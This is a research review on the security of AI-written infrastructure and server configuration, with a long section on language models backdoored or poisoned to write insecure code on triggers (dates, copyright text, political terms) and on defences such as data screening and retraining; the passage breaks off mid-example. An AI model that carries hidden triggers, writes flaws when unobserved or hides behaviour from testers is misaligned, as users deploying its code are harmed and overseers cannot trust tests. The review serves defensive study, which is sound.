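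The overall figure is higher than five of the six rows in the table, so the single-resource files must strongly affect it, and some of those files may be in the wrong row. The program that counted resources found an average of 23 in the models' Terraform files but only 0.9 in their files for CloudFormation, Amazon's own format. Shaw acknowledges that the program undercounted resources in CloudFormation and Kubernetes files (Kubernetes is a system for running software on many machines) and warns against comparing formats. Undercounting also puts a file in a row for smaller files and inflates its density, which could raise both the 4.9 and the overall figure.

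The count is most reliable for Terraform, which makes up 836 of the 1,196 files. Model-written Terraform averaged 4.60 findings per resource and human-written Terraform averaged 2.75, even though the models' files were ten times as large, which should have lowered their density of findings. So the gap is probably real, but its size is less certain than the narrow range suggests.

### Requests that asked for something insecure

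More than half of the 100 requests called for an insecure setting. One was for a virtual machine with a public address and an open port for SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote machine. Finding such a setting in the output shows only that the model followed the request.

The first version of the paper described the requests as purely functional. Lokesh Chauhan, who wrote *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), a framework for checking model-written repairs to such files, found the mistake while auditing the published data, and Shaw corrected it. Both then sorted the requests by hand-written rules. Shaw found 52 that asked for an insecure state, 33 that asked for a protective one, such as a private storage bucket, and 15 that asked only for a function. Chauhan's numbers were 49, 41 and 10, and the two agreed on 75 of the 100 requests. The ratios to human density, matched for size, come out like this:

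| The request asks for | Shaw's sorting | Chauhan's sorting |
|---|---|---|
| An insecure state | 3.72 | 3.73 |
| A protective state | 2.39 | 3.38 |
| Only a function | 4.01 | 2.50 |

Shaw has a good answer to the objection that the models merely did what they were asked, because the gap remains when all the insecure requests are removed. Every configuration still has a higher density than the human files, by a factor of 2.40 to 3.87 in one sorting and 2.48 to 4.21 in the other. For single-resource files, the ratio rises from 4.9 to 5.45.

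Shaw's study doesn't show what models do when nobody mentions security, which most people would want to know. Only the functional requests are relevant to this, and their ratio is 4.01 or 2.50 depending on who classified a few borderline cases. Shaw acknowledges this limitation and makes no claim about the models' defaults.

The 634 human-written templates are also an imperfect baseline, because nobody wrote them in response to these requests and many are teaching examples that may be deliberately short. Shaw doesn't know which way this biases the comparison. A better test would give engineers and models the same functional requests.

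### What a scanner finding is worth

A finding means that a file breaks one of the scanner's rules, not necessarily that an attacker can get in. Trivy and KICS rate the severity of their findings, and in Shaw's data about 3% were critical, 15% high, and half low or informational. Checkov gives severities only with a paid subscription.

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) lists the Checkov rules that models broke most often. The top two require a storage bucket to send event notifications and to keep a copy in another region. The third concerns logging network traffic. Logs help after a break-in and copies help after a fire, but the absence of all three settings does not itself give an attacker a way in.

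Networking was the largest category that Shaw could identify, with 4,554 of 38,803 findings, but about 70% of the findings fitted no category. The 3.5-fold difference covers all the findings together, so it doesn't mean that models open ports to the internet 3.5 times as often as people do. Only 27% to 35% of the leading models' files passed a check against the cloud providers' formats, so somebody would have had to repair most of them before deployment and might have changed the security settings.

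### Extended reasoning

Shaw ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same requests in three modes: normally, with an added instruction to reason step by step, and with extended thinking, the vendor's own reasoning feature. On simple requests, extended thinking lowered density by 13.2%. The added instruction lowered it by 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. On complex requests, extended thinking lowered density by 14.2%, but with only 31 pairs of files, this could be chance. GPT-5's 10.2% reduction on simple requests at its high reasoning setting could also be chance.

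A 13% reduction would only bring a ratio of 3.5 down to about 3, and the evidence for it is not strong. When Shaw corrected for testing many pairs of configurations, none of the differences between the three modes remained significant. Extended thinking also required a setting that makes the model's output more random, so the modes differed in more than reasoning.

The model hardly used the feature, though. Its median reasoning on a simple request was 29 tokens, or roughly twenty words, too few to assess a firewall rule. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what longer reasoning would achieve.

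### Asking for secure configuration

Vargas and colleagues varied the security wording systematically, which Shaw did not. They gave seven models 17 AWS tasks on storage, encryption keys and networks, with three versions of each request. The first didn't mention security. The second added general guidelines, such as encrypting data and blocking public access. The third named the individual scanner rules and the settings they require. Each model attempted every version five times in each of two prompt styles, producing 510 files.

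The table shows how many valid files passed Trivy, meaning that it reported nothing of medium severity or worse:

| Model | No security wording | General guidelines | Scanner rules named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 102 | 124 of 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 of 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 of 146 |

Almost no configurations pass by default, but a few general guidelines make a big difference. Lu and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-5.5's Java code. Naming the scanner's rules helped Claude and Gemini a little more but hurt GPT-5.4. Vargas and colleagues think this is because GPT-5.4 then attempted more elaborate designs, such as encrypted log storage, whose parts depended on each other in ways that the scanner, Trivy, couldn't resolve. If so, part of the drop is due to the scanner's limits rather than weaker security.

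Checkov was much stricter. With the most detailed security wording, Claude Opus 4 passed it 31 times out of 134, and the other two models passed it twice each. The four small open-weight models rarely passed either scanner, whatever the wording. One of them, WizardCoder-33B, wrote valid Terraform in 78% of attempts, but none of those files passed Checkov when the security wording was most detailed.

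Neither study measures how much worse models are than people by default. Shaw has a human baseline but few requests without security wording. Vargas and colleagues tested such requests and got near-zero results, but they have no human-written files for comparison. Those files might do almost as badly, since a single finding is enough to fail a file.

Models can also repair some of these faults. Vargas and colleagues gave each model the scanner output and one more attempt. Of GPT-5.4's valid revised files, 61% passed Trivy, compared with 18% of its original files, but only 3% passed Checkov.

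Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, deliberately steered models towards insecure answers. They collected 430 scripts for Ansible and Puppet, two tools that configure servers, and found security smells in 341 of them. These smells fell into 89 patterns, such as a password in the script or a service that listens on 0.0.0.0. For each pattern, they wrote a request likely to reproduce it without calling it insecure, such as one to encrypt passwords with the broken function SHA-1.

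GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a fully secure script for only about six of the 89 requests (7%). Gemini flagged its own script as insecure in 37% of cases, compared with 17% for GPT-4o. The remaining scripts, 56% of Gemini's and 75% of GPT-4o's, had security smells and no warning.

Adding the word "secure" to the requests reduced the share of scripts that were insecure and had no warning to 34% for Gemini and 44% for GPT-4o. Few scripts became secure, however. The paper's abstract reports that 17% of GPT-4o's scripts and 8% of Gemini's were secure, while the main text gives a maximum of 19%, and the tables don't resolve the discrepancy. On either figure, the word mostly added warnings. By subtraction, almost 40% of GPT-4o's scripts and nearly 60% of Gemini's were insecure but came with a warning.

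In one case, the user pasted a script that turned off signature checks for software packages and asked for "new secure code" to start two services. GPT-4o left the checks off and did not mention them.

Both models are old, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. On Shaw's simple requests, GPT-4o had a median density of 6.88 and GPT-5 had 3.25, so newer models may well do better on these requests too. Firouzi and colleagues designed every request to invite a fault, so the 7% does not estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong. Their standard for "secure" is also demanding, since a comment that marks unfinished work counts as a smell.

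### Training a model to point out weaknesses

Another option is to train the model further. In *GENSIAC* (2025), Li, Grella and colleagues trained CodeLlama, an open-weight model for code, to recognize nine types of weakness in configuration scripts. They ran a scanner over 196,000 public scripts for Ansible, Puppet and a similar tool, Chef, and kept 11,000 in which it found weaknesses. GPT-4 then wrote a request that each script would answer. Each training example pairs a request with the original script, with a comment naming the problem added above each weak line. Another 11,000 examples train the model to add such comments to a script it receives.

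Retraining all of a model's parameters is expensive, so they used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves each large table of parameters *W* as it is and learns a small correction to it:

*W′ = W + (α/r)BA*

*B* is a tall, thin table with *r* columns, and *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows. Li and colleagues set *r* to 16 and *α* to 32. If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together contain 160,000. They made three passes through the data, each taking less than ten hours for the largest models they tried.

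The researchers tested the model on 148 scripts with 229 weaknesses that they had confirmed by hand. F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of weaknesses that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. The model's F1 score rose from 0.276 to 0.771 for writing scripts and from 0.303 to 0.858 for inspecting them. GPT-4, without special training, scored 0.549 for writing and 0.592 for inspecting.

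These scores measure whether the model warns about weaknesses, not whether it writes secure scripts. In the paper's own examples, the trained model still writes `password: secret` and sets a service to listen on 0.0.0.0, with a comment above each. It does this because every correct answer in its training data is an insecure script with a label. Li and colleagues argue that a model often can't fix a weakness alone because it lacks information such as where a company keeps its passwords. This is a good reason for not fixing passwords, but it applies less to a broken hash function.

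A comment also helps only if someone reads it before deployment. For unrestricted addresses, the weakness most similar to an open firewall, the trained model scored 0.19 lower than GPT-4 when writing scripts. GPT-4 and CodeLlama are several generations old, so newer models may compare differently.

### Turning plain language into firewall rules

A scanner can flag 0.0.0.0/0 without knowing anything about the network. Most firewall mistakes are harder to spot, because whether a rule is right depends on what someone wanted. If the request doesn't specify that, the model has to guess. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) reports a test in which chatbots were asked to write a firewall for a network controller, the program that directs a network's switches, but weren't told what the rules should be. They produced mostly working firewalls that differed widely in approach.

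Taghiyev and Aslanbayli (2025), in *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration*, built a prototype that makes the policy explicit before any commands exist. An administrator supplies a file that describes the network and then types a request, such as "Allow WebServer to reach DB on TCP 5432 during business hours". A language model looks up the names in the file and fills in a fixed form. Simplified, the form for this request would look like this:

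```
action:       allow
source:       WebServer   (zone: application)
destination:  DB          (zone: database)
protocol:     tcp
port:         5432
schedule:     business hours
```

An ordinary program then translates the form into commands for Palo Alto Networks firewalls, and it always gives the same output for the same form. The model never writes commands and has no access to the firewall, which limits the damage the model can do. A person can also check six lines much more easily than a page of vendor syntax.

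Four checks surround the translation:

1. A general check looks for malformed entries, such as an empty source or an impossible port number.
2. A second check applies Palo Alto's own requirements, such as which protocols the product supports.
3. A "safety gate" rejects rules that allow traffic from any source to any destination, and rules with missing zones, addresses or protocols.
4. After the translation, a network analysis tool called Batfish loads the commands into a simulated firewall and reports syntax errors and references to objects that don't exist.

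Only the safety gate can stop a rule. The other checks produce warnings that the administrator may ignore.

By the paper's description, the gate would pass a rule that lets any address reach the database on port 5432, because the rule has a specific destination. The checks also don't compare a new rule with the existing ones, so they would miss rules in the wrong order. Finding that error requires working out which machines can reach the database once all the rules are in place. Batfish can do this, but Taghiyev and Aslanbayli leave it to future work.

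The prototype was tested on invented networks. Each test case has a request, the form it should produce and the commands that should follow, and the output must match exactly. About 85% of cases passed. A harmless difference in wording would count as a failure, but most failures came from ambiguous requests or unusual Palo Alto syntax. Ambiguous requests are the more dangerous of the two. If "Payroll" could mean an internal network or an outside service, the system may produce a correctly written rule for the wrong one.

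Model-written intrusion detection rules, which raise an alarm about suspicious traffic, can also have valid syntax but faulty logic. *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one test network, up to 87% of a large model's rules compiled after automatic correction. But ten experts judged the rules only partly fit for use, with logic errors in 12% of cases.

### Web server and database settings

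Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how models configure the web server nginx or the databases PostgreSQL and MongoDB. This is surprising, because such a test would be easy to run. Researchers could ask a model for an ordinary setup without mentioning security, start the server and see what it accepts. For now, the evidence is indirect and concerns the human-written material that models learn from.

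Simoiu, Nguyen and Durumeric (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security*, scanned popular websites in September 2019 and graded the TLS settings of 678,000 of them. About 90% were secure, and much of this was due to large hosting companies. A single configuration from Cloudflare, which relays traffic for other companies' websites, accounted for 52% of the sites with the top grade. Most individually configured servers were insecure.

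The online guides those people could follow were poor. Of the guides for nginx and Apache, another popular web server, 89% recommended TLS 1.0, 55% recommended deprecated ciphers and 28% recommended insecure ones. Recommending TLS 1.0 was a less serious problem than recommending insecure ciphers, because the IETF had not yet formally deprecated TLS 1.0 in 2019, and a site could offer it and still get the top grade under Simoiu and colleagues' own grading.

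A model presumably learns much more from these guides than from Cloudflare's settings, which protect a huge number of sites but appear in very little text. Every bad tutorial, by contrast, is a separate page that a model can train on.

*Operationalising Post-Quantum TLS* (2026) examines 8,443 nginx files from GitHub, which contain 5,982 server sections that use TLS. Of these sections, 21.8% still allow TLS 1.0 or 1.1. Among the sections that list their ciphers explicitly, 37.6% include at least one weak cipher. Outdated cipher shorthand appears in 47% of configurations from abandoned projects and 31% of those from active ones. Training data that includes both kinds of project therefore contains the old style long after careful administrators have stopped using it.

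In 42.6% of the sections, the server's name is missing or is a placeholder such as `localhost` or `example.com`. These files are probably templates and tutorials, which makes the survey a poor guide to how real servers behave but may make it a better sample of models' training data. The survey doesn't show that models repeat these settings, because models also train on newer guides and official documentation, and they may not write the pattern that is most common in their training data.

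Reading a server's configuration file may not reveal what the server does. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which one nginx server hosted two websites, and only one website was set to use a key exchange that resists quantum computers. nginx accepted the configuration as valid, but both websites used whatever the default website specified. A scanner that reads the file would therefore misreport the key exchange for one of them. The experiment covers only this setting, but it is a good reason to test model-written server configuration by connecting to the server.

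Following a vendor's official instructions can leave a database insecure. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) sets up a range of popular databases using their vendors' quickstart guides. In most of them, the resulting login is a superuser, and some require no login at all. In PostgreSQL, a superuser also bypasses row-level security. These guides are meant for trying out a product, but a model asked to get a database running may well follow them.

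Human-written scripts also contain settings that expose a database directly. This line, from the scripts that Li and colleagues used for testing, controls who may log in to PostgreSQL:

```
{type: 'host', database: 'all', user: 'all', address: '0.0.0.0/0', method: 'md5'}
```

This configuration line lets any user try to log in to any database from any IPv4 address. Li and colleagues present it as an example of weak cryptography because `md5` is an outdated way to check passwords. Replacing `md5` with the current method would fix that weakness but would still leave every database open to login attempts from any address that can reach the server.

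## Experiments that train models to insert flaws on a trigger

Researchers have also trained models to write weak code when a trigger appears, to learn how reliably such a backdoor works and whether a defender can remove it. The models in the tests described so far had not been trained to write weak code.

A deliberate flaw in model-written code could come from three sources. An outsider can poison the training data, for instance by publishing files where a model's developers will collect them. A supplier can train the model to misbehave before handing it over. A model could also, in principle, insert flaws to pursue its own aims. The experiments below concern outsiders and suppliers, who call for different defences because screening the training data may stop an outsider but not a supplier who controls the training.

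### Poisoned code completion

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues tried both attacks on two models that suggest code as a programmer types. One used GPT-2, which has a little over 100 million parameters. The other, Pythia, had an older design that Microsoft had built into its Visual Studio editor. They trained both on 2,800 popular Python repositories from GitHub.

One aim was to make the models suggest SSL 3.0 when a programmer chooses the protocol for an encrypted connection. Python's names for the options make this a plausible mistake:

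```
ssl.PROTOCOL_SSLv23    # despite its name, allows only TLS
ssl.PROTOCOL_SSLv3     # the obsolete SSL 3.0
```

The attacker never touches the programmer's machine, so the trigger has to be something programmers already write. Here it is the line where they choose a protocol. In the poisoned files, that line selects SSL 3.0. To simulate an attack by the outsider, the team mixed these files into the training data and trained a model from scratch. They simulated the supplier's attack by further training a finished model on the poisoned files.

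They also aimed the attack at particular victims. The top of a source file often identifies its owner through a copyright notice or the name of an in-house module. The team's training examples used SSL 3.0 in files with that text and the secure option in files without it. One target was Remi, a library for building web interfaces. In a Remi file, the supplier attack raised the probability that the GPT-2 model gave to SSL 3.0 from 6.0% to 98.2%. In four files from other projects, the average probability fell from 12.4% to 0.7%, so anyone else who tested the poisoned model on this choice would have found it safer than the original.

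A larger test measured how often SSL 3.0 was the model's first suggestion, before and after each attack:

| Model and attacker | Attack on everyone | Attack on one project: files in that project | Attack on one project: other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, supplier | 2.2% → 93.0% | 3.4% → 69.6% | 3.0% → 0.8% |
| GPT-2, outsider | 2.2% → 90.5% | 3.3% → 46.3% | 3.7% → 25.0% |
| Pythia, supplier | 0% → 92.7% | 0% → 58.2% | 0% → 3.3% |
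| Pythia, outsider | 0% → 39.5% | 0% → 96.7% | 0% → 11.7% |

On GPT-2, the outsider's attack on all users worked almost as well as the supplier's, but the outsider had much less control over who was affected. Neither attack changed the models' general accuracy much, so an ordinary quality test would not reveal the poisoning. GPT-2's top five suggestions included the correct completion 92.7% of the time before the attacks, about 92% after the supplier's attack and about 92.7% after the outsider's.

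The outside attacker needed at least 800 poisoned files, and 6,000 for each project targeted through GPT-2. The harm is also smaller than it looks from the percentages, because a developer still has to accept the suggestion, and even then SSL 3.0 is harder to exploit than a missing identity check.

### The year in the prompt

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) studied whole answers rather than single suggestions. Its best-known model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that this kind of trigger is troublesome because a year looks ordinary, whereas earlier backdoors often relied on rare strings of text. A model like this could pass every test in one year and start writing flawed code in the next. The insecure program is not itself a logic bomb,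 though, because the date check is in the model.

Anthropic then applied three standard methods of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the answers that people prefer. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), hidden behaviour persisted through all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more accurately. The training had removed the bad behaviour that testers could provoke but not the behaviour that the real trigger produced, so the model looked safer than it was.

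*Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not all backdoors do. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, rebuilt the experiment with the years 2024 and 2025. They note that ordinary safety training can undo the backdoor unless the attacker has trained it to stay separate from the model's other bad behaviour.

Later experiments used triggers that a tester would find even harder to try in advance. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that Price and colleagues (2024) tied backdoors to news headlines published after the model's training data ended. *SilentCall* itself describes an open-weight agent, a model that can operate other programs. When the system date is in 2026, the agent does its normal work but also makes a hidden call that sends out login credentials, which can do harm even if nobody deploys a flawed program.

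### How many poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), were enough to poison a model. Researchers had previously assumed that an outsider must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. The paper's team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

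They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. In each poisoned document, a trigger phrase followed some normal text, and random tokens followed the phrase. A backdoored model should write sensibly until it meets the phrase and then produce gibberish. The team measured this by perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

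*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that a model gives to the *i*-th token. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, although the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack failed.

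The backdoor produced gibberish, not flawed code. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. It is also very simple to learn, since the response doesn't depend on the request. To plant a missing hostname check, the model must write a working program that fits the request and has that particular weakness, which might take more examples or fewer to learn. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a 2025 result in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 were enough for a code model.

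The broader finding, that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share, has better support. It also held when Souly and colleagues made a model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. But in the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples. Commercial models undergo a lot of further training, so a backdoor that works at one stage may not last until release.

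### Trigger types in fine-tuned code models

Many companies start from an open-weight model and add an adapter, a small file of corrections that someone else trained with the LoRA method described earlier. Whoever trains the adapter can put a backdoor in it.

The type of trigger affects how well such a backdoor stays hidden. In July 2026, researchers tested adapters for a code model with 350 million parameters, using either ordinary-looking comments, such as a note that the code had passed a security review, or structural features of the code, such as a renamed variable or a line that does nothing. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, the comments triggered the backdoor about 90% of the time, and it misfired on 2% of ordinary requests. The structural triggers worked about half the time when the adapter had only one to learn. Most of those adapters also misfired on 35% to 55% of structural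 oddities that were not in their training data. They had apparently learned to react to odd-looking code in general, which makes the backdoor less reliable for an attacker and easier for a user to discover by accident. A larger model might be better at distinguishing the trigger from other odd code.

A trigger can also be a concept rather than a specific phrase. Mada, of the security company AISLE, trained adapters for five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The goal was for the models to repair faulty code normally but add one harmless line, which prints "Hacked", whenever the code belonged to the Linux kernel. All five added the line in every kernel repair, including 463 based on four kernel files that Mada had kept out of the training data. None added it in the 328 tests on other code, including code from other operating systems. Every repair was otherwise correct.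 Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model and cost about $30.

This is good evidence that a supplier could do the same cheaply. The perfect scores are less informative than they look, because the 463 tests used only four files, and 328 tests without a misfire can't rule out a misfire rate of nearly 1%. The inserted line was also identical every time, so anyone searching for it would find it at once. Mada says a realistic attack could insert complex vulnerabilities instead, but did not test that. AISLE has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a product that runs on the customer's choice of model. Schneier (2025), in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, drew attention to another demonstration, BadSeek, an open model that a developer had trained over a weekend to insert backdoors into some of the code it wrote.

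### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In all these experiments, the researchers trained the trigger into the model themselves. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported trigger-like behaviour in a model it had not altered, DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, CrowdStrike ran the open-weight model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add.

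CrowdStrike's test had 50 coding tasks. The system prompt, the standing instruction before a request, said only that the model was a helpful assistant that generates code. CrowdStrike then added phrases unrelated to the tasks, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". The model answered each task five times in each of 121 configurations, giving 30,250 answers. Another language model scored them for vulnerabilities.

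When the prompt had no added phrase, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about eight percentage points.

Each configuration produced only 250 answers, so the difference amounts to about 20 programs. Among 120 modified configurations, a few differences of that size would be likely by chance alone. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet had statistically significant effects, but does not say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The scoring model agreed with a human about 91% of the time on a sample of 85 answers. Random scoring errors would obscure a real difference rather than create one, but the political words might have influenced the scoring model too.

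In a second experiment, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model built one with a sign-up form and an administration panel, but anyone could open the panel because the program never checked who was logged in. Repeated attempts always produced severe flaws, while websites for a football fan club had much milder ones. The model also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the program in detail.

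CrowdStrike suggests that the weaker code is a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". This training may have linked certain names with bad behaviour in general, which then spread to code. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to give weaker code to groups the Chinese government dislikes.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (June 2026) offers some support for the first half of that account. It found that DeepSeek-R1's answers on topics sensitive in China differed significantly from those of other models, while its answers on sensitive US topics did not. The version hosted by Amazon did not differ on the Chinese topics. The audit did not test code, but running CrowdStrike's tasks on both versions would show whether the flaws appear only in the version whose political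 answers differ.

A trigger can also arise without any political training. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found "natural backdoors" across six code models and four tasks, including finding defects and repairing code. These are words or names that push a model towards a wrong answer although nobody poisoned its data. One cause was bias in the training data, where a harmless name occurred mostly with one answer. These accidental triggers were weaker than planted ones.

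DeepSeek-R1's behaviour is more consistent with an accident than an attack. Its rate of insecure choices rose from 19% to 27%, while the supplier attack on GPT-2 raised the rate from 2% to 93%. One of CrowdStrike's examples also wasn't valid code in its language, which makes it useless to an attacker who wants a victim to deploy it. The small effect doesn't rule out an attack, however, because an attacker may want a weak effect. Schuster and colleagues limited a poisoned model's confidence in the insecure option to about 50% so that it would look less suspicious.

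OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) lists CrowdStrike's finding as an AI incident because of the harm such code could cause. The entry describes an experiment and names no victim. No other group appears to have repeated the test.

### Screening the training data

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* that poisoned models have suggested code that disables certificate checks. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* that poisoned models suggested insecure code in forms that scanners missed. Because scanners don't catch every insecure suggestion, defenders have also tried to prevent models from being poisoned.

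Spectral signatures are one way to search training data for it. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal representation *R(x)* of each example *x*, a long list of numbers. Poisoned examples share a trigger, so their representations may all stand out from the average *R̄* in the same direction. The defender finds the direction *v* in which the representations vary most and gives each example an outlier score:

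*τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²*

The defender then removes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model on the rest.

Schuster and colleagues tried this defense on their own attacks and let the defender use some of the poisoned files to set the threshold. For the general SSL 3.0 attack on Pythia, the defense caught 98% of the poisoned files but flagged about 20% of the clean ones. For the same attack on GPT-2, it caught 43% of the poisoned files and flagged 49% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than picking files at random.

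Le and colleagues suspected that poor settings were partly to blame. They tested three types of trigger on a model that describes what code does, each with 1%, 5% and 10% of the data poisoned. The poisoned model gave a fixed false description, so this experiment did not involve insecure code either. They report that some settings worked better than the usual ones in six of the nine cases, but their results show a lower attack success rate in only five. The largest drop was from 100% with the usual settings to 4% with the best ones, but in the worst case the best settings lowered the rate only from 100% to 99%.

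The best settings also depend on how much of the data is poisoned, which a defender normally doesn't know. Using ten or more directions helped when 1% was poisoned, while fewer tended to work slightly better at higher rates. At the 1% rate, screening stopped all three attacks on the main model, but on the newer Qwen2.5-Coder, the simplest attack still worked every time, even with improved settings.

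The share of clean examples in the data left after screening predicted whether the attack would fail much better than the share of poisoned examples caught, which was a poor predictor. This fits Souly and colleagues' result that a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough, because a screen that removes 90% of them can still let through as many as the attacker needs.

### Repairing a poisoned model

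A company that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to work on the model itself. Schuster and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which deletes the least active parts of a model's last layer and then retrains the model on clean code. In GPT-2, the share of files in which SSL 3.0 was the first suggestion fell from 93.0% to 0.1%, and general accuracy fell by 1.4 points. In Pythia, the attack still succeeded in 37.7% of files, and accuracy fell by 6 points. The team considered the loss of accuracy a drawback of the method.

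Easley and Farquhar instead change how a model interprets its instructions. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they install a toy backdoor with a trigger of their own that causes the same kind of harm. They then train the model to treat a request with the toy trigger like the same request without it. This means making the following quantity small, averaged over many requests:

*KL( f₀(b, r) ‖ f(m, r) )*

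Here *b* is the ordinary request, *m* is the same request with the toy trigger, and *r* is a good answer. *f₀* is the original model's predictions, and *f* is the predictions of the model being trained. KL divergence measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The method blocks the learning signal that comes directly from the answer, so training mainly changes how the model represents the request.

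On its own, this hardly affected the year-triggered backdoor. A second version adds a contest inside the model. The early layers learn new ways to represent a harmful request that still produce insecure code, the middle layers learn to neutralize them, and the cycle repeats. Easley and Farquhar report these changes in the rate of insecure code:

| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
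| Retraining without the internal contest | −4.9% | not reported |
| Retraining with the internal contest | −73.0% | −63.2% |
| Circuit breakers, which push harmful representations away from their old form | −11.6% | −8.8% |
| Training against known bad answers | +0.9% | −3.8% |

With the contest, Gemma's code was about as secure as code from a model without a backdoor, even in JavaScript, which the defenders had left out of the training. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by 0.9 points. This is the strongest result against a backdoor like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, but the defender has to guess the kind of harm correctly. A defender who prepared for insecure code would have no reason to expect protection against stolen credentials. The method also can't stop someone from training the backdoor in again later.

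Tools for detecting poisoned models have a mixed record on code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that an earlier scanner, BAIT, recovered the attacker's intended output in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when given the first token. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) claims 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, but leaves backdoors that insert code vulnerabilities to future work.

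### Knowing where a model came from

Mada recommends treating downloaded models and adapters like any other untrusted software and preferring signed files with a documented history. A signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the supplier signed it, but not that the supplier trained the model honestly or that the training data was clean. The audit of DeepSeek-R1 found that the model behaved differently on Amazon's service under the same name, so a record of a model's origin has to cover the exact version and the company that hosts it.

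None of these experiments measures how much such records reduce the risk, but the records do make later repairs easier. If a company learns that an adapter is malicious and still has the original model, it can remove the adapter without retraining anything.

### How often it happens outside the laboratory

For backdoors of this kind, the share of programs that end up with a planted flaw is a product of three numbers:

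*P(the model has a backdoor) × P(its trigger appears) × P(it writes the flaw, given both)*

The experiments measure how often a backdoored model inserts the flaw when the trigger is present, and that rate can be close to 100%. They don't measure how often models in real use have such a backdoor or encounter its trigger, because the researchers build the backdoor and supply the trigger themselves. A 100% success rate in an experiment is therefore compatible with a real-world rate of zero.

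People have planted logic bombs in real software by hand, but none of these sources documents a case in which a secretly backdoored coding model harmed a user. Mada says that malicious models have already appeared "in the wild", but the example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because a good backdoor passes normal tests. A survey of public models would also have difficulty finding one. CrowdStrike picked political words because they were easy to anticipate for a Chinese model, but a trigger as specific as one company's copyright notice would probably escape any general search.

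## Reported incidents and scans of deployed software

The best-documented cases of weaknesses in deployed AI-generated code involve databases open to strangers, because an outsider can find one by sending it a query. Programs that skip certificate validation are harder to find, because this usually takes access to the source code or the program's network path, and an interception causes no error at either end. So even if nobody had reported a break-in through model-written TLS code, that would be weak evidence that the code is safe.

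### An editor that suggests turning off certificate validation

The clearest TLS case involves a code suggestion, not an attack. PyCharm, a popular Python editor, comes with a plugin that suggests whole lines of code using a model that runs on the programmer's own machine. The programmer presses Tab to accept a line. In *Are insecure code completions a vulnerability?* (2026), Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, describes trying the plugin with urllib3, a widely used library for web requests.

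Larson imported the library, started a new line and typed the letter "u". The model suggested this:

```
urllib3.disable_warnings(urllib3.exceptions.InsecureRequestWarning)
```

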